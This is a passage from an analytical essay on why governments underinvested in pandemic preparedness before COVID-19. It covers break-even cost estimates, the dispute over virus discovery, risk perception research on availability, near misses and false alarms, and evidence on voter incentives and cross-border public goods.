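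Newer modelling suggests a larger danger than either. In *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues report about a 20 percent chance per decade of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, and an average of 2.5 million deaths a year. Nobody had this estimate before 2020, so it can't be used to fault decisions officials made then. But even the older, lower figures support the claim that the expected harm was large.

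### Spending and the break-even test

Nobody has a good total for what the world spent on pandemic preparedness before 2020. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) gives figures for donor spending on health work that benefits many countries at once, which includes preparedness but also research on neglected diseases and support for international health leadership. Donors gave $5.9 billion for this work in 2013, $7.3 billion in 2015 and $7.0 billion in 2017.

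The total fell by only about 4 percent after 2015 and was still well above its 2013 level, although Brookings interprets these figures as panic followed by neglect. The category's share of all donor health funding fell more, from 29 to 24 percent, mainly because donors were giving more to other areas of health. Funding was small compared with the risk, however. Even if donors had spent all $7.0 billion on pandemics, it would have been 1.4 percent of a $500 billion expected loss. National budgets would add to this, but the two main American preparedness grant programmes together came to less than $1 billion in 2019.

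Such a gap between expected loss and spending does not by itself prove neglect, because it does not show how much harm the next dollar would prevent. If no known measure reduced pandemic risk, it would be right to spend nothing, even with an expected loss of $500 billion. Conversely, if a $1 million measure could halve a $10 million loss, leaving it unfunded would be neglect, even though the loss is small.

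A break-even calculation gives the smallest effect that would make a programme worth its cost. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed spending about $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. With an expected loss from pandemics of $500 billion a year, the programme would pay for itself if it removed 0.9 percent of that loss. It could do this by making every pandemic slightly less harmful, or by having a 9 percent chance of reducing the loss by a tenth.

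The result depends on the estimated loss and the price. The Monitoring Board cited an average cost of $1 to $2 per person per year for most countries to reach an acceptable level of preparedness, which would be up to about $15 billion a year for the whole world.

| Expected loss per year | Break-even for $4.5 billion a year | Break-even for $15 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (Fan and colleagues) | 0.9% | 3% |
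| $125 billion (the same, with pandemics a quarter as likely) | 3.6% | 12% |
| $80 billion (lost income only) | 5.6% | 19% |
| $20 billion (lost income only, with pandemics a quarter as likely) | 23% | 75% |

The $4.5 billion programme looks doubtful only under a combination of several pessimistic assumptions, and ignoring the value of people's lives is a strange assumption for a health programme. The case for the larger programme is weaker, though it would probably also help with ordinary illness, because a laboratory that can identify a new virus can also test for tuberculosis.

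Breaking even is still a low standard. If the $4.5 billion programme removed 0.9 percent of the loss, it would prevent about 6,500 deaths a year at a cost of roughly $700,000 each. If another health programme could save a life for $10,000, preparedness would have to prevent 450,000 deaths a year to do as well on deaths alone. That is more than 60 percent of the deaths that Fan and colleagues expect from influenza each year. Preparedness would also protect people's incomes, which many health programmes do much less. Passing the break-even test is therefore a good reason to spend more on preparedness, but not necessarily to take the money from malaria programmes.

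### What would have worked

Advocates of preparedness claimed that it would do much more than break even. According to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year on human and animal health systems would bring benefits of more than $30 billion a year. The board also put the cost of a pandemic like that of 1918 at $3 trillion. If such a pandemic would otherwise happen about once a century, its average cost is $30 billion a year, so the claimed benefit is equivalent to preventing it completely, which no health system can be guaranteed to do. If the spending prevented a tenth of the damage, the benefit would be $3 billion a year, and the programme would roughly break even before counting any lives saved.

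There was some direct evidence that preparation helps. The board credited Nigeria's existing epidemic control system with stopping Ebola quickly when it arrived during the West African epidemic. In 2018, South Korea contained a second introduction of MERS, and India identified and contained an outbreak of Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats, in Kerala. The board chose which successes to mention, and all three viruses spread much less easily than SARS-CoV-2. These cases show that laboratories and contact tracing can stop some outbreaks, but not how well they would work against a virus that people pass on before they feel ill.

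Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that there are still few economic evaluations of pandemic measures. Experts also found it hard to tell which countries were well prepared. The United States and Britain topped the 2019 preparedness ranking but later had far higher death rates from COVID-19 than South Korea or Taiwan. A government that doubled its preparedness budget in 2015 might have spent the money on the wrong things.

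This uncertainty weakens the charge of neglect less than it seems to, because finding out what works is itself a useful and inexpensive measure. Governments could have paid for trials of masks or tests of contact-tracing systems during an ordinary influenza season. Some purchases also needed little research, such as the masks that earlier exercises had found to be in short supply.

### The dispute over finding viruses in advance

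Scientists disagreed most openly about whether to search for dangerous viruses in animals before they infect people. The US Agency for International Development launched PREDICT in 2009 to do this. The programme sampled bats, rodents, monkeys and other animals, and trained staff and supported laboratories in the countries where it worked. Kemenesi and Kurucz (2025) report in *The Wild Side of Science* that it found more than 900 viruses, including a new species of ebolavirus.

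In 2018 some of the scientists behind PREDICT proposed a much larger survey, the Global Virome Project. They estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses from the families that matter most, and that between 631,000 and 827,000 of these might be able to infect people. They thought they could find most of the undiscovered viruses in ten years for about $1.2 billion. With this catalogue, researchers could look for the most dangerous viruses, monitor places where people are exposed to them and start work on vaccines early.

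Knowing where viruses live can also lead to simple advice. Before COVID-19, National Geographic reported that one team studying SARS-like bat viruses was testing people who worked in Chinese wildlife markets and farms. The team did not expect the wildlife trade to disappear, so it was trying to persuade farmers to choose safer animals, such as farmed bamboo rats rather than wild-caught bats.

Later in 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in the journal *Nature* that governments should spend money on surveillance and not on prediction. They accepted that surveys of animal viruses would teach biologists a great deal. But very few of these viruses cause an epidemic in people, and a genetic sequence does not show which of them will. Even a very large survey would cover only a small part of the viruses in nature, and viruses keep evolving after someone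 has catalogued them. Holmes and his colleagues recommended monitoring people instead, especially where they live close to animals, and sequencing the viruses of patients with unexplained illnesses.

The Global Virome Project would have cost about $120 million a year, so to break even it would have needed to prevent only 0.024 percent of a $500 billion loss. Almost any cheap proposal would pass that test, so it can't settle this argument. The disagreement is about whether the same money would prevent more harm if spent in clinics or on sampling viruses in wild animals, and nobody had measured the benefit of either.

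COVID-19 gave more support to the critics. No published survey had singled out SARS-CoV-2 before people fell ill with it, and the spike protein research behind the vaccines had drawn on MERS, a virus already known to infect people. But the proposed survey had not begun, so its supporters can say that nobody had tried their approach on the scale they wanted. PREDICT was also partly the kind of programme the critics favoured, since its laboratories and trained staff could help with any virus that appeared.

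Collecting viruses has its own risks. Sharma and colleagues warn that accidental releases become more likely as more laboratories do high-level research on dangerous microbes, and that laboratories don't report accidents consistently. The unresolved dispute over where SARS-CoV-2 came from has made this objection more prominent than it was in 2018. The objection applies much less to sequencing samples from sick people than to growing animal viruses in a laboratory.

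### Influenza, other diseases and hindsight

Governments had done so much about influenza that it is hard to say they ignored pandemics. By 2019 manufacturers could produce an estimated 6.4 billion doses of pandemic influenza vaccine, and WHO had arranged to receive more than 400 million doses for countries that needed them. A surveillance network of 151 laboratories in 115 countries tracked the virus. Given the record of past pandemics, influenza was a reasonable priority. Coronaviruses had caused only two global outbreaks before COVID-19, according to *Global health 2050*, and these had killed far fewer people than influenza. Fan and colleagues recommended focusing preparation mainly on influenza.

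But the influenza programme had gaps and covered little besides influenza. Most manufacturers still used vaccine technology from the 1960s, which was slow and expensive, and the Monitoring Board found "very little progress" in developing vaccines and treatments for other respiratory viruses. Sharma and colleagues report modelling in which expected losses from influenza are about twice those from new coronaviruses. If that is roughly right, influenza should have received the most money, but coronavirus research should have received much more than the $41 million it got in 2018.

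Other infections were killing more people. *Shifting patterns and competing explanations for infectious disease priority in global health* (Smith, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) lists diarrhoeal diseases, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria as each causing more than 625,000 deaths a year. SARS killed 774 people in total. A health minister in a poor country who bought malaria drugs instead of preparing for a new coronavirus probably made the right choice.

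By expected deaths, however, pandemic influenza belongs in the same group as these four. Its figure of 720,000 a year comes from a model, whereas theirs are for actual deaths. Smith and colleagues compared eight infectious diseases by aid, research, drug company trials and news coverage, and the order of priority did not consistently match the number of deaths in any of these. It is therefore doubtful that governments and donors passed over pandemics because they were concentrating on the diseases that killed the most people. Rich countries could also have paid the $4.5 billion a year proposed in 2016 without cutting aid for malaria.

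Hindsight is a more difficult problem, because people remember the warnings that came true. Experts had warned about H5N1 bird flu since 1997, but it had not caused a pandemic by late 2026. A fair judgment of whether the world should have known would count those warnings as well as Baric's 2015 statement. The outcome alone does not show whether a decision was bad, since cancelling fire insurance is a mistake even if the house never burns down.

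The fair test of neglect is whether what people knew at the time justified more spending, and several parts of the case pass it. The $4.5 billion proposal and the $500 billion estimate both appeared before COVID-19. Marani and colleagues published their study afterwards, but they fitted their curve for the intensity of epidemics to events before 1946, so COVID-19 could not have raised it. The argument for spending more would have been just as good if the virus had never emerged, though far fewer people would have heard it.

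The evidence for neglect is strongest for basic capacity to detect and control outbreaks, because governments failed to meet a standard they had set themselves. They had all adopted the International Health Regulations, which require this capacity, but by 2018 only a third of countries had it. The G7 group of rich countries promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build it, but did not monitor whether this happened. By July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans and 51 had worked out what their plans would cost, but according to the Monitoring Board, none of the plans was fully funded.

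## How people judge rare dangers between disasters

Governments knew about pandemic risk before 2020 and still spent too little on it. Part of the reason is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and a rare danger has few examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability*. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, probably because words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

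Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall, such as a frightening film, a recent accident or a large number of news stories about a disease.

Some events seem so unusual that people have no examples to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to imagine how the event could come about, and treat it as nearly impossible if no plausible story occurs to them. They argued for this without running an experiment, but they cited a 1962 study in which the geographer Robert Kates found that people managing land on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience". These people seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from the worst recent flood. A health official who remembered SARS might likewise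 find it easier to imagine another SARS than a coronavirus that people pass on before they feel ill.

### Dread and signals

Fear also depends on the kind of danger. From the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed. Most of the ratings reflected two broad qualities, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable and could kill many people at once, and unfamiliarity was high for hazards that were new, invisible or poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to reduce it. Experts' ratings of risk followed yearly deaths more closely than other people's did.

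A new and deadly virus is both dreaded and unfamiliar, which helps to explain why SARS caused far more alarm than seasonal influenza, although influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people every year. That reaction can be reasonable. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff criticised formulas that measure an accident's harm to society by deaths alone. They argued that an accident also signals future trouble, so one that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes worse accidents seem more likely. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, yet it led to much stricter and more expensive regulation.

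People react less to such signals as they get used to them. Peter Sandman (2012), a risk communication consultant, points out that familiar hazards in general stop provoking outrage and that people then get careless. H5N1 bird flu has been in and out of the news since 1997, so it now seems much less strange, whether or not it has become less likely to cause a pandemic.

### Does news coverage make a disease seem worse?

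Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *Medicine in the Popular Press*, tested whether people think a disease is more serious when they have heard about it in the news. They chose five diseases that North American newspapers and magazines often covered: anthrax, SARS, West Nile virus, Lyme disease and avian flu. They paired each with a rarely covered disease that had similar symptoms, death rates and means of transmission. For example, they matched SARS with Lassa fever, and Lyme disease with babesiosis, another infection spread by ticks.

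The 52 psychology students in the first experiment rated the often-covered diseases as more serious than the rarely covered ones, at 7.8 out of 10 on average compared with 6.7, but did not expect more people to catch them. Half the students, chosen at random, saw only the diseases' names. The rest also read a short description of each disease, and the gap in their ratings was much smaller. A second experiment with 43 medical students found a similar gap, but descriptions did not significantly reduce it. When 12 graduate students compared the paired diseases without seeing their names, they picked the rarely covered one as worse 78 percent of the time. Young and colleagues concluded that the media can bias people's perceptions of disease.

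Sandman (2008) thought the experiments did not show that news coverage causes concern about a disease. Journalists cover what their audience already cares about, so concern may also cause coverage, and both may result from something about the disease itself. He also objected that a disease can be serious without being especially deadly to the people who catch it now. Avian flu could start a pandemic and anthrax could be used as a weapon, so North Americans have good reason to care more about them than about yellow fever. Of the five often-covered diseases, he thought only West Nile virus had arguably received too much attention.

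Sandman was right that the graduate students' comparison was inconclusive, because a list of symptoms leaves out the danger of a pandemic. But that danger does not explain the ratings well either. Avian flu was the most likely source of a pandemic in 2008, yet the psychology students rated it only 0.6 points above hantavirus, the smallest gap of the five pairs. The gap between anthrax and tularemia was three times as large. Perhaps some students had never heard of tularemia and gave it a cautious, middling score.

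Following the same people or the same country over time gives better evidence about cause. *The Effects of Zika Virus Risk Coverage on Familiarity, Knowledge and Behavior* compared 2,783 American news items from February to September 2016 with a survey of 37,180 people over the same months. The total amount of coverage influenced how familiar people were with Zika and how much they knew about it, but what the stories reported about transmission and birth defects did not. This suggests that a drop in coverage matters even if the remaining stories are accurate, though the survey did not measure how serious people thought the disease was.

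### Why experience misleads

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare events because most people have never lived through one. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, an official who is supposed to prepare for it has about a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of finishing a 20-year career without seeing it happen.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) studied the effect of such limited experience on 100 students in Israel. Half the students read descriptions of pairs of gambles, with the odds stated. The other half saw two buttons on a screen. Each press showed one possible result, and they could press as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent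 chose the certain loss, much as people buy insurance, compared with only 28 percent of those who learned from the buttons.

Most students had stopped pressing too early. The median student pressed the two buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing a result that comes up one time in ten. Across all six pairs of gambles, 78 percent of the students saw the rare result less often than its true probability would imply.

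Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, examined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description. The largest cause was that people saw only small samples of outcomes. But some difference remained even when they had seen nearly the true proportions, so better information would probably not remove it completely.

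These results suggest why specialists and the public can disagree about pandemics without either side being careless. A historian of the 1918 influenza knows the danger from descriptions, while a young finance minister in 2015 had mostly lived without it. The historian may overestimate the danger, because people who read about a rare outcome tend to give it too much weight. The students could easily have pressed the buttons more often, but a minister can't get decades of extra experience. The nearest substitute is to study other countries and earlier centuries.

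### Nine years of flood insurance

American homeowners buy more flood insurance after a flood, but the increase is temporary, even though the history of flooding is available to anyone who looks. They can see official flood maps, and they decide each year whether to buy insurance, at a price that does not rise because their home has flooded. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) combined records of all these policies with the locations of large floods. A year after a flood, affected communities had 9 percent more policies per person than just before it. The number then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the earlier level. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) found a similar brief increase in Georgia between 1978 and 2010.

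One more flood should hardly change anyone's estimate of flood risk in a place with decades of records. Gallagher calculated how much the estimate should change if homeowners used the whole record since 1958, but this could not explain how much insurance they bought. They behaved as if old floods counted for less than recent ones. Television coverage of floods also led people to buy insurance. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one bought about a third as much extra insurance as the flooded community did, regardless of distance or whether the two had similar flood histories.

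The decline in flood insurance may reflect people moving as well as forgetting. Some of those who remembered a flood had presumably left, and newcomers may not have known about it. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which supports this explanation, but counties with many new arrivals did not show a significantly different pattern from counties with few. Whether people forget or are replaced may hardly matter for a country's pandemic policy, since a health ministry also loses knowledge of an outbreak when experienced staff retire.

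People seem to find old events harder to use than recent ones when judging risk. Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases, for which people's judgments were much closer to what the standard theory of learning predicts. The cancer cases all happened within three years, while the floods were spread over decades. Dropping flood insurance was not always a mistake, however, because most policies cost 30 to 40 percent more than the damage they were expected to cover.

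### How much should a quiet period count?

A quiet period is some evidence that a danger is smaller than people feared, so a sensible person should lower their estimate a little. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a certain kind of outbreak is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent, for an average of 2 percent. Then 17 years pass without one, about the time between SARS and COVID-19.

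The probability of 17 quiet years is 0.99 to the 17th power, or 84 percent, if the yearly chance is 1 percent, and 0.97 to the 17th power, or 60 percent, if it is 3 percent. Quiet was likely either way, but somewhat more likely with the lower rate. If the two rates were considered equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing an estimate in light of evidence, gives the lower rate a new probability of 0.84/(0.84 + 0.60), or about 59 percent, and the higher rate 41 percent. The new estimate of the yearly chance is 0.59 × 1% + 0.41 × 3%, or about 1.8 percent.

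So 17 quiet years justify lowering the estimate by less than a tenth. An outbreak would have raised it from 2 to 2.5 percent in a single year, and the estimate would then have taken about 54 quiet years to return to 2 percent. American homeowners, by contrast, went back to their old habits in nine years. American hospital preparedness awards also fell far more between 2003 and 2019 than this example would justify, although some of the early money went on one-off purchases.

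How much quiet years should lower the estimate depends on how uncertain people were to begin with. If the two possible rates had been 0.1 percent and 3.9 percent, the average would still be 2 percent, but 17 quiet years would lower it to 1.4 percent. The calculation also assumes that the true rate stays the same. If more travel or more contact with animals is raising the risk, a quiet past is an even weaker reason to relax.

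### Near misses and SARS

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. People can learn from near misses without suffering the harm of a disaster, but they often learn the wrong lesson. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people working for NASA to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. When the mission survived only through luck, they rated the manager about as highly as when nothing had gone wrong, and much higher than when similar decisions ended in failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses felt safer and chose riskier options than those who did not.

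People who had come through a near miss with a hurricane or flood took fewer precautions against the next one, and so did professional risk experts, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011). Some of this may be sensible, since a house that has stood through three hurricanes may really be sturdy. But it is a mistake if the house survived only because each storm turned away.

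People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a 2012 paper in which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people take more risks after a near miss that they see as a disaster that did not occur. They take more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

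SARS gave reason for both alarm and reassurance. It showed that an unknown coronavirus could jump from animals to people and reach several continents within weeks, but also that isolation and contact tracing could stop such a virus. In 2006, WHO's Western Pacific office published a history subtitled *How a Global Epidemic Was Stopped*. Sandman recalls that SARS at first looked like virologists' worst fears come true, and that it took some time to learn that traditional public health measures worked against it. They worked largely because SARS patients were most infectious several days after they fell ill, when many were already in hospital. There was no reason to expect the next coronavirus to share that lucky feature.

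Scientists who studied bat viruses mostly took SARS as a warning. Taiwan and Canada did too. Taiwan built its epidemic command centre the year after the outbreak, and Canada created a national public health agency in 2004. Britain, which had only a handful of cases, seems to have taken SARS as proof that such diseases could be controlled, judging by the low death toll its 2017 risk register listed for a new infectious disease. This contrast fits the research on near misses, but only countries like Britain had a near miss that they could misread. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan and more than 40 in Canada, so it was a real disaster for both.

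### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

Early in 1976 an influenza virus from pigs that resembled the virus of 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the expected pandemic never came. Doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in people who had received it, and the government stopped the programme in December. The vaccine had caused roughly one additional case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people who took it.

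The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg investigated the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the US government in 1978. By their account, the experts involved privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent. If those estimates were reasonable, the most likely outcome was always that no pandemic would occur, and the fact that none did doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

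The response is harder to defend than the warning. In March, officials made a single decision to produce the vaccine and give it to everyone, without planning a point at which they would reconsider if the virus failed to spread. Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, had favoured making the vaccine and storing it until there was more evidence. Others argued that influenza spreads so fast that vaccination might then start too late. But by October there had been no further outbreak for months, and the side effects of vaccinating millions of healthy people mattered more to the decision.

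### The H1N1 pandemic of 2009

WHO declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, and people disputed how bad it was. Rich countries bought huge amounts of vaccine, much of which they never used. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, called it a false pandemic. In June 2010 a report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. The medical journal BMJ reported that some of WHO's influenza advisers had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from its advice. Critics also noticed that shortly before the declaration, WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website.

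WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, replied that commercial interests had never influenced her decisions. WHO's formal criteria concerned how widely a virus was spreading, not how severe it was, and had not included the phrase on the website. Chan had described the pandemic as moderate on the day she declared it, and expected most patients to recover without treatment. In 2011 a committee of outside experts, convened by WHO and chaired by Fineberg, found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for lacking a good way to measure severity.

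The pandemic was real, despite the charge that it was false. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a 2012 study estimated that the virus had killed about 280,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. The criticism about severity is more convincing. Many governments had written their plans for a much deadlier virus, and the word "pandemic" triggered those plans however deadly the virus was. The decision to declare a pandemic was honest, but the secrecy about advisers made it look suspicious.

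### Justified warnings and later trust

Even a well-judged warning about a rare disaster will usually not be followed by one. Suppose a stockpile costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm in a pandemic. It is worth buying if the chance of a pandemic is above 5 percent. An official who recommends it when the chance is 10 percent is right to do so, yet no pandemic will follow nine out of ten such recommendations. The chance that no pandemic follows any of five recommendations in a row is 59 percent.

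False alarms are common because years without a dangerous virus greatly outnumber years with one. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recommends judging a warning signal by how often it raises false alarms and misses real threats, together with an estimate of the risk. For example, if a virus capable of causing a pandemic appeared in 2 percent of years, 1,000 years would include 20 with such a virus. A surveillance system that detected 90 percent of these viruses and raised a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years would give 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A stricter system would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss some of the 18 viruses.

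People who judge warnings only by whether a disaster followed will conclude that experts keep exaggerating. Sandman complained in 2008 that avian flu, like SARS before it, was becoming a symbol of foolish worry about diseases that had not yet killed many people. He instead faulted the news coverage for dying down too quickly and not explaining the pandemic threat clearly enough.

False alarms may not make people ignore later warnings, despite the story of the boy who cried wolf. In 1996 many people in South Carolina prepared for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast less than two months later. Dillon reports in *Close encounters* that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a loss of trust between the two storms and found no evidence of one. Memories of earlier alarms are only one influence on how people respond to a warning. In *The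 social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) emphasise what a warning contains and how it reaches people.

Tornadoes provide contrary evidence. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. Residents there get many warnings, so they have more chances to learn from repetition than two hurricanes provide.

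Pandemic warnings are much rarer than tornado warnings, but a single unpopular vaccination campaign may do lasting damage. In surveys analysed by Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues, about 10 percent of adults in France opposed vaccination in general in 2005, and 38 percent did in 2010, after the H1N1 campaign. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the pandemic being milder than people had expected from the effect of the arguments about side effects and drug company profits.

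Stating the odds may protect trust better than warning less often. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used weather forecasts to decide whether to treat icy roads. Reducing false alarms had only a small effect on their trust and decisions, while adding the probability of freezing helped more. In 1976, the officials who asked President Ford to vaccinate the country against swine flu did not give him a probability.

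## Why governments spend little on prevention

Even a government that judged the risk of a pandemic correctly might spend too little on prevention. Suppose a pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting each year. A president who pays for preparedness has about an 8 percent chance of facing a pandemic within a four-year term, and if one comes later, a successor will get the credit. Voters notice the taxes that pay for preparation, but if it stops an outbreak from spreading, they may not notice that anything happened.

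### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this problem in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For almost every county, they collected data on the vote for the president's party, the damage from floods, storms and other natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual party loyalty would not distort the result, and allowed for national swings.

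Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.8 percentage points. On average, the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no statistically significant effect on the vote, and its estimated effect was slightly below zero. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

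Yet preparedness spending prevented far more damage than it cost. When it rose by 1 percent, damage in the next election cycle was about 0.105 percent lower. The extra 1 percent cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Flood defences last for years, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings, adjusted for interest and wear, and estimated a total of about $15 per dollar.

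The $15 figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones. None of the preparedness programmes was specifically for disease, so the figure is weak evidence of the return on pandemic preparedness.

In Healy and Malhotra's study, short memories did not seem to explain why voters ignored preparedness, because voters gave no reward even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Large projects did no better than small ones. Who received the money mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid directly to them.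 Voters may therefore have been responding partly to who received the money, and not only to whether it was spent before or after a disaster. Under either explanation, a disease laboratory would win few votes, because it works before the disaster and pays voters nothing directly.

### Do voters oppose preparedness?

Americans say they want more spending before disasters, according to *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). The study surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, and counted all spending ahead of a disaster, including preparedness, as "prevention". In 2021, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. People also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support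 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

The preference extended to disease. In 2023, support for prevention spending was nearly the same whether people were asked about natural disasters or public health disasters. In the 2021 survey, most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government thought the federal government should have spent more before COVID-19 to prepare for a pandemic like it. The pandemic may have raised these numbers, since support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points between the two surveys. But when an earlier study asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median person gave 48 percent to preparedness. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that this is a far larger share than the United States spends.

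Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. The survey described prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which comes close to implying that it works. Real voters can reward preparedness only if they hear about it, believe that it works and care enough to let it affect their vote. Gilens and colleagues limit their claim to candidates whose spending on prevention and relief is equally visible.

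From 1990 to 2022, American voters approved 9 of the 11 referendums (82 percent) that state legislatures put to them solely on preparing for natural disasters, compared with about 75 percent of all referendums from state legislatures. The difference amounts to less than one referendum, but voters clearly did not reject preparedness when asked about it directly. One of these measures was a $4.1 billion flood-defence bond that Californians passed in 2006 with 64 percent of the vote. Healy and Malhotra attribute its passage to Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before, and suspect that such interest is temporary.

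An experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year, suggests why voters might want preparedness and still not reward it. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness*, asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. The descriptions randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on preparedness or relief and whether the work had succeeded. People gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts. But they valued successful preparedness about as highly as successful relief, so they had apparently expected preparedness to fail. Over six rounds, people who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed became more likely to reward it, although Hartmann treats this result as only suggestive.

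Weller and Jamieson (2023) found that information had a similar effect in public health. *Correcting Myopia* reports two online experiments with more than 3,400 people, using COVID-19 as the setting. Showing people evidence that preparedness works increased their support for it, even among those who had thought public health programmes ineffective. This is encouraging, but the experiments measured what people say they support, while Healy and Malhotra studied how people vote.

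Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers, says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more in prevention. A cautious governor might still wait until another politician has won an election by doing so.

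### When the benefits cross borders

A country that stops an outbreak protects its neighbours too, whether or not they helped to pay. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of its benefits and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, apply the term to preventing and containing pandemics. They add that countries with urgent needs find it especially hard to pay for protection against a distant risk.

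An example shows how this can lead to low spending even when everyone understands the danger. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each pay $4 billion for a programme against outbreaks. In the first case, each programme reduces expected losses by $3 billion in each country, whether or not the other programme exists. In the second case, a virus could emerge in either country and would soon spread to the other, so the programmes save each country $10 billion if both exist and nothing if only one does. The table shows each country's net gain in billions of dollars.

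| Who pays | If each programme helps by itself | If the programmes only work together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A +2, B +2 | A +6, B +6 |
| Only A | A −1, B +3 | A −4, B 0 |
| Only B | A +3, B −1 | A 0, B −4 |
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

If each programme helps by itself, country A does better by not paying, whatever country B does. If B pays, A gains $3 billion by not paying and $2 billion by paying as well. If B does not pay, A would lose $1 billion by paying alone. B is in the same position, so neither pays, although both would be better off if both did. A treaty could solve this if each country could check that the other was paying.

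If each programme works only when the other is also funded, neither country can benefit from the other's spending without paying too. Each wants to pay if it is confident that the other will, but one of them may be unable to. If B cannot afford its programme, A's $4 billion is wasted, and everyone's protection depends on the country least able to detect an outbreak. A would still come out $2 billion ahead if it paid for both programmes, so helping a poor country build laboratories can be in a rich country's own interest.

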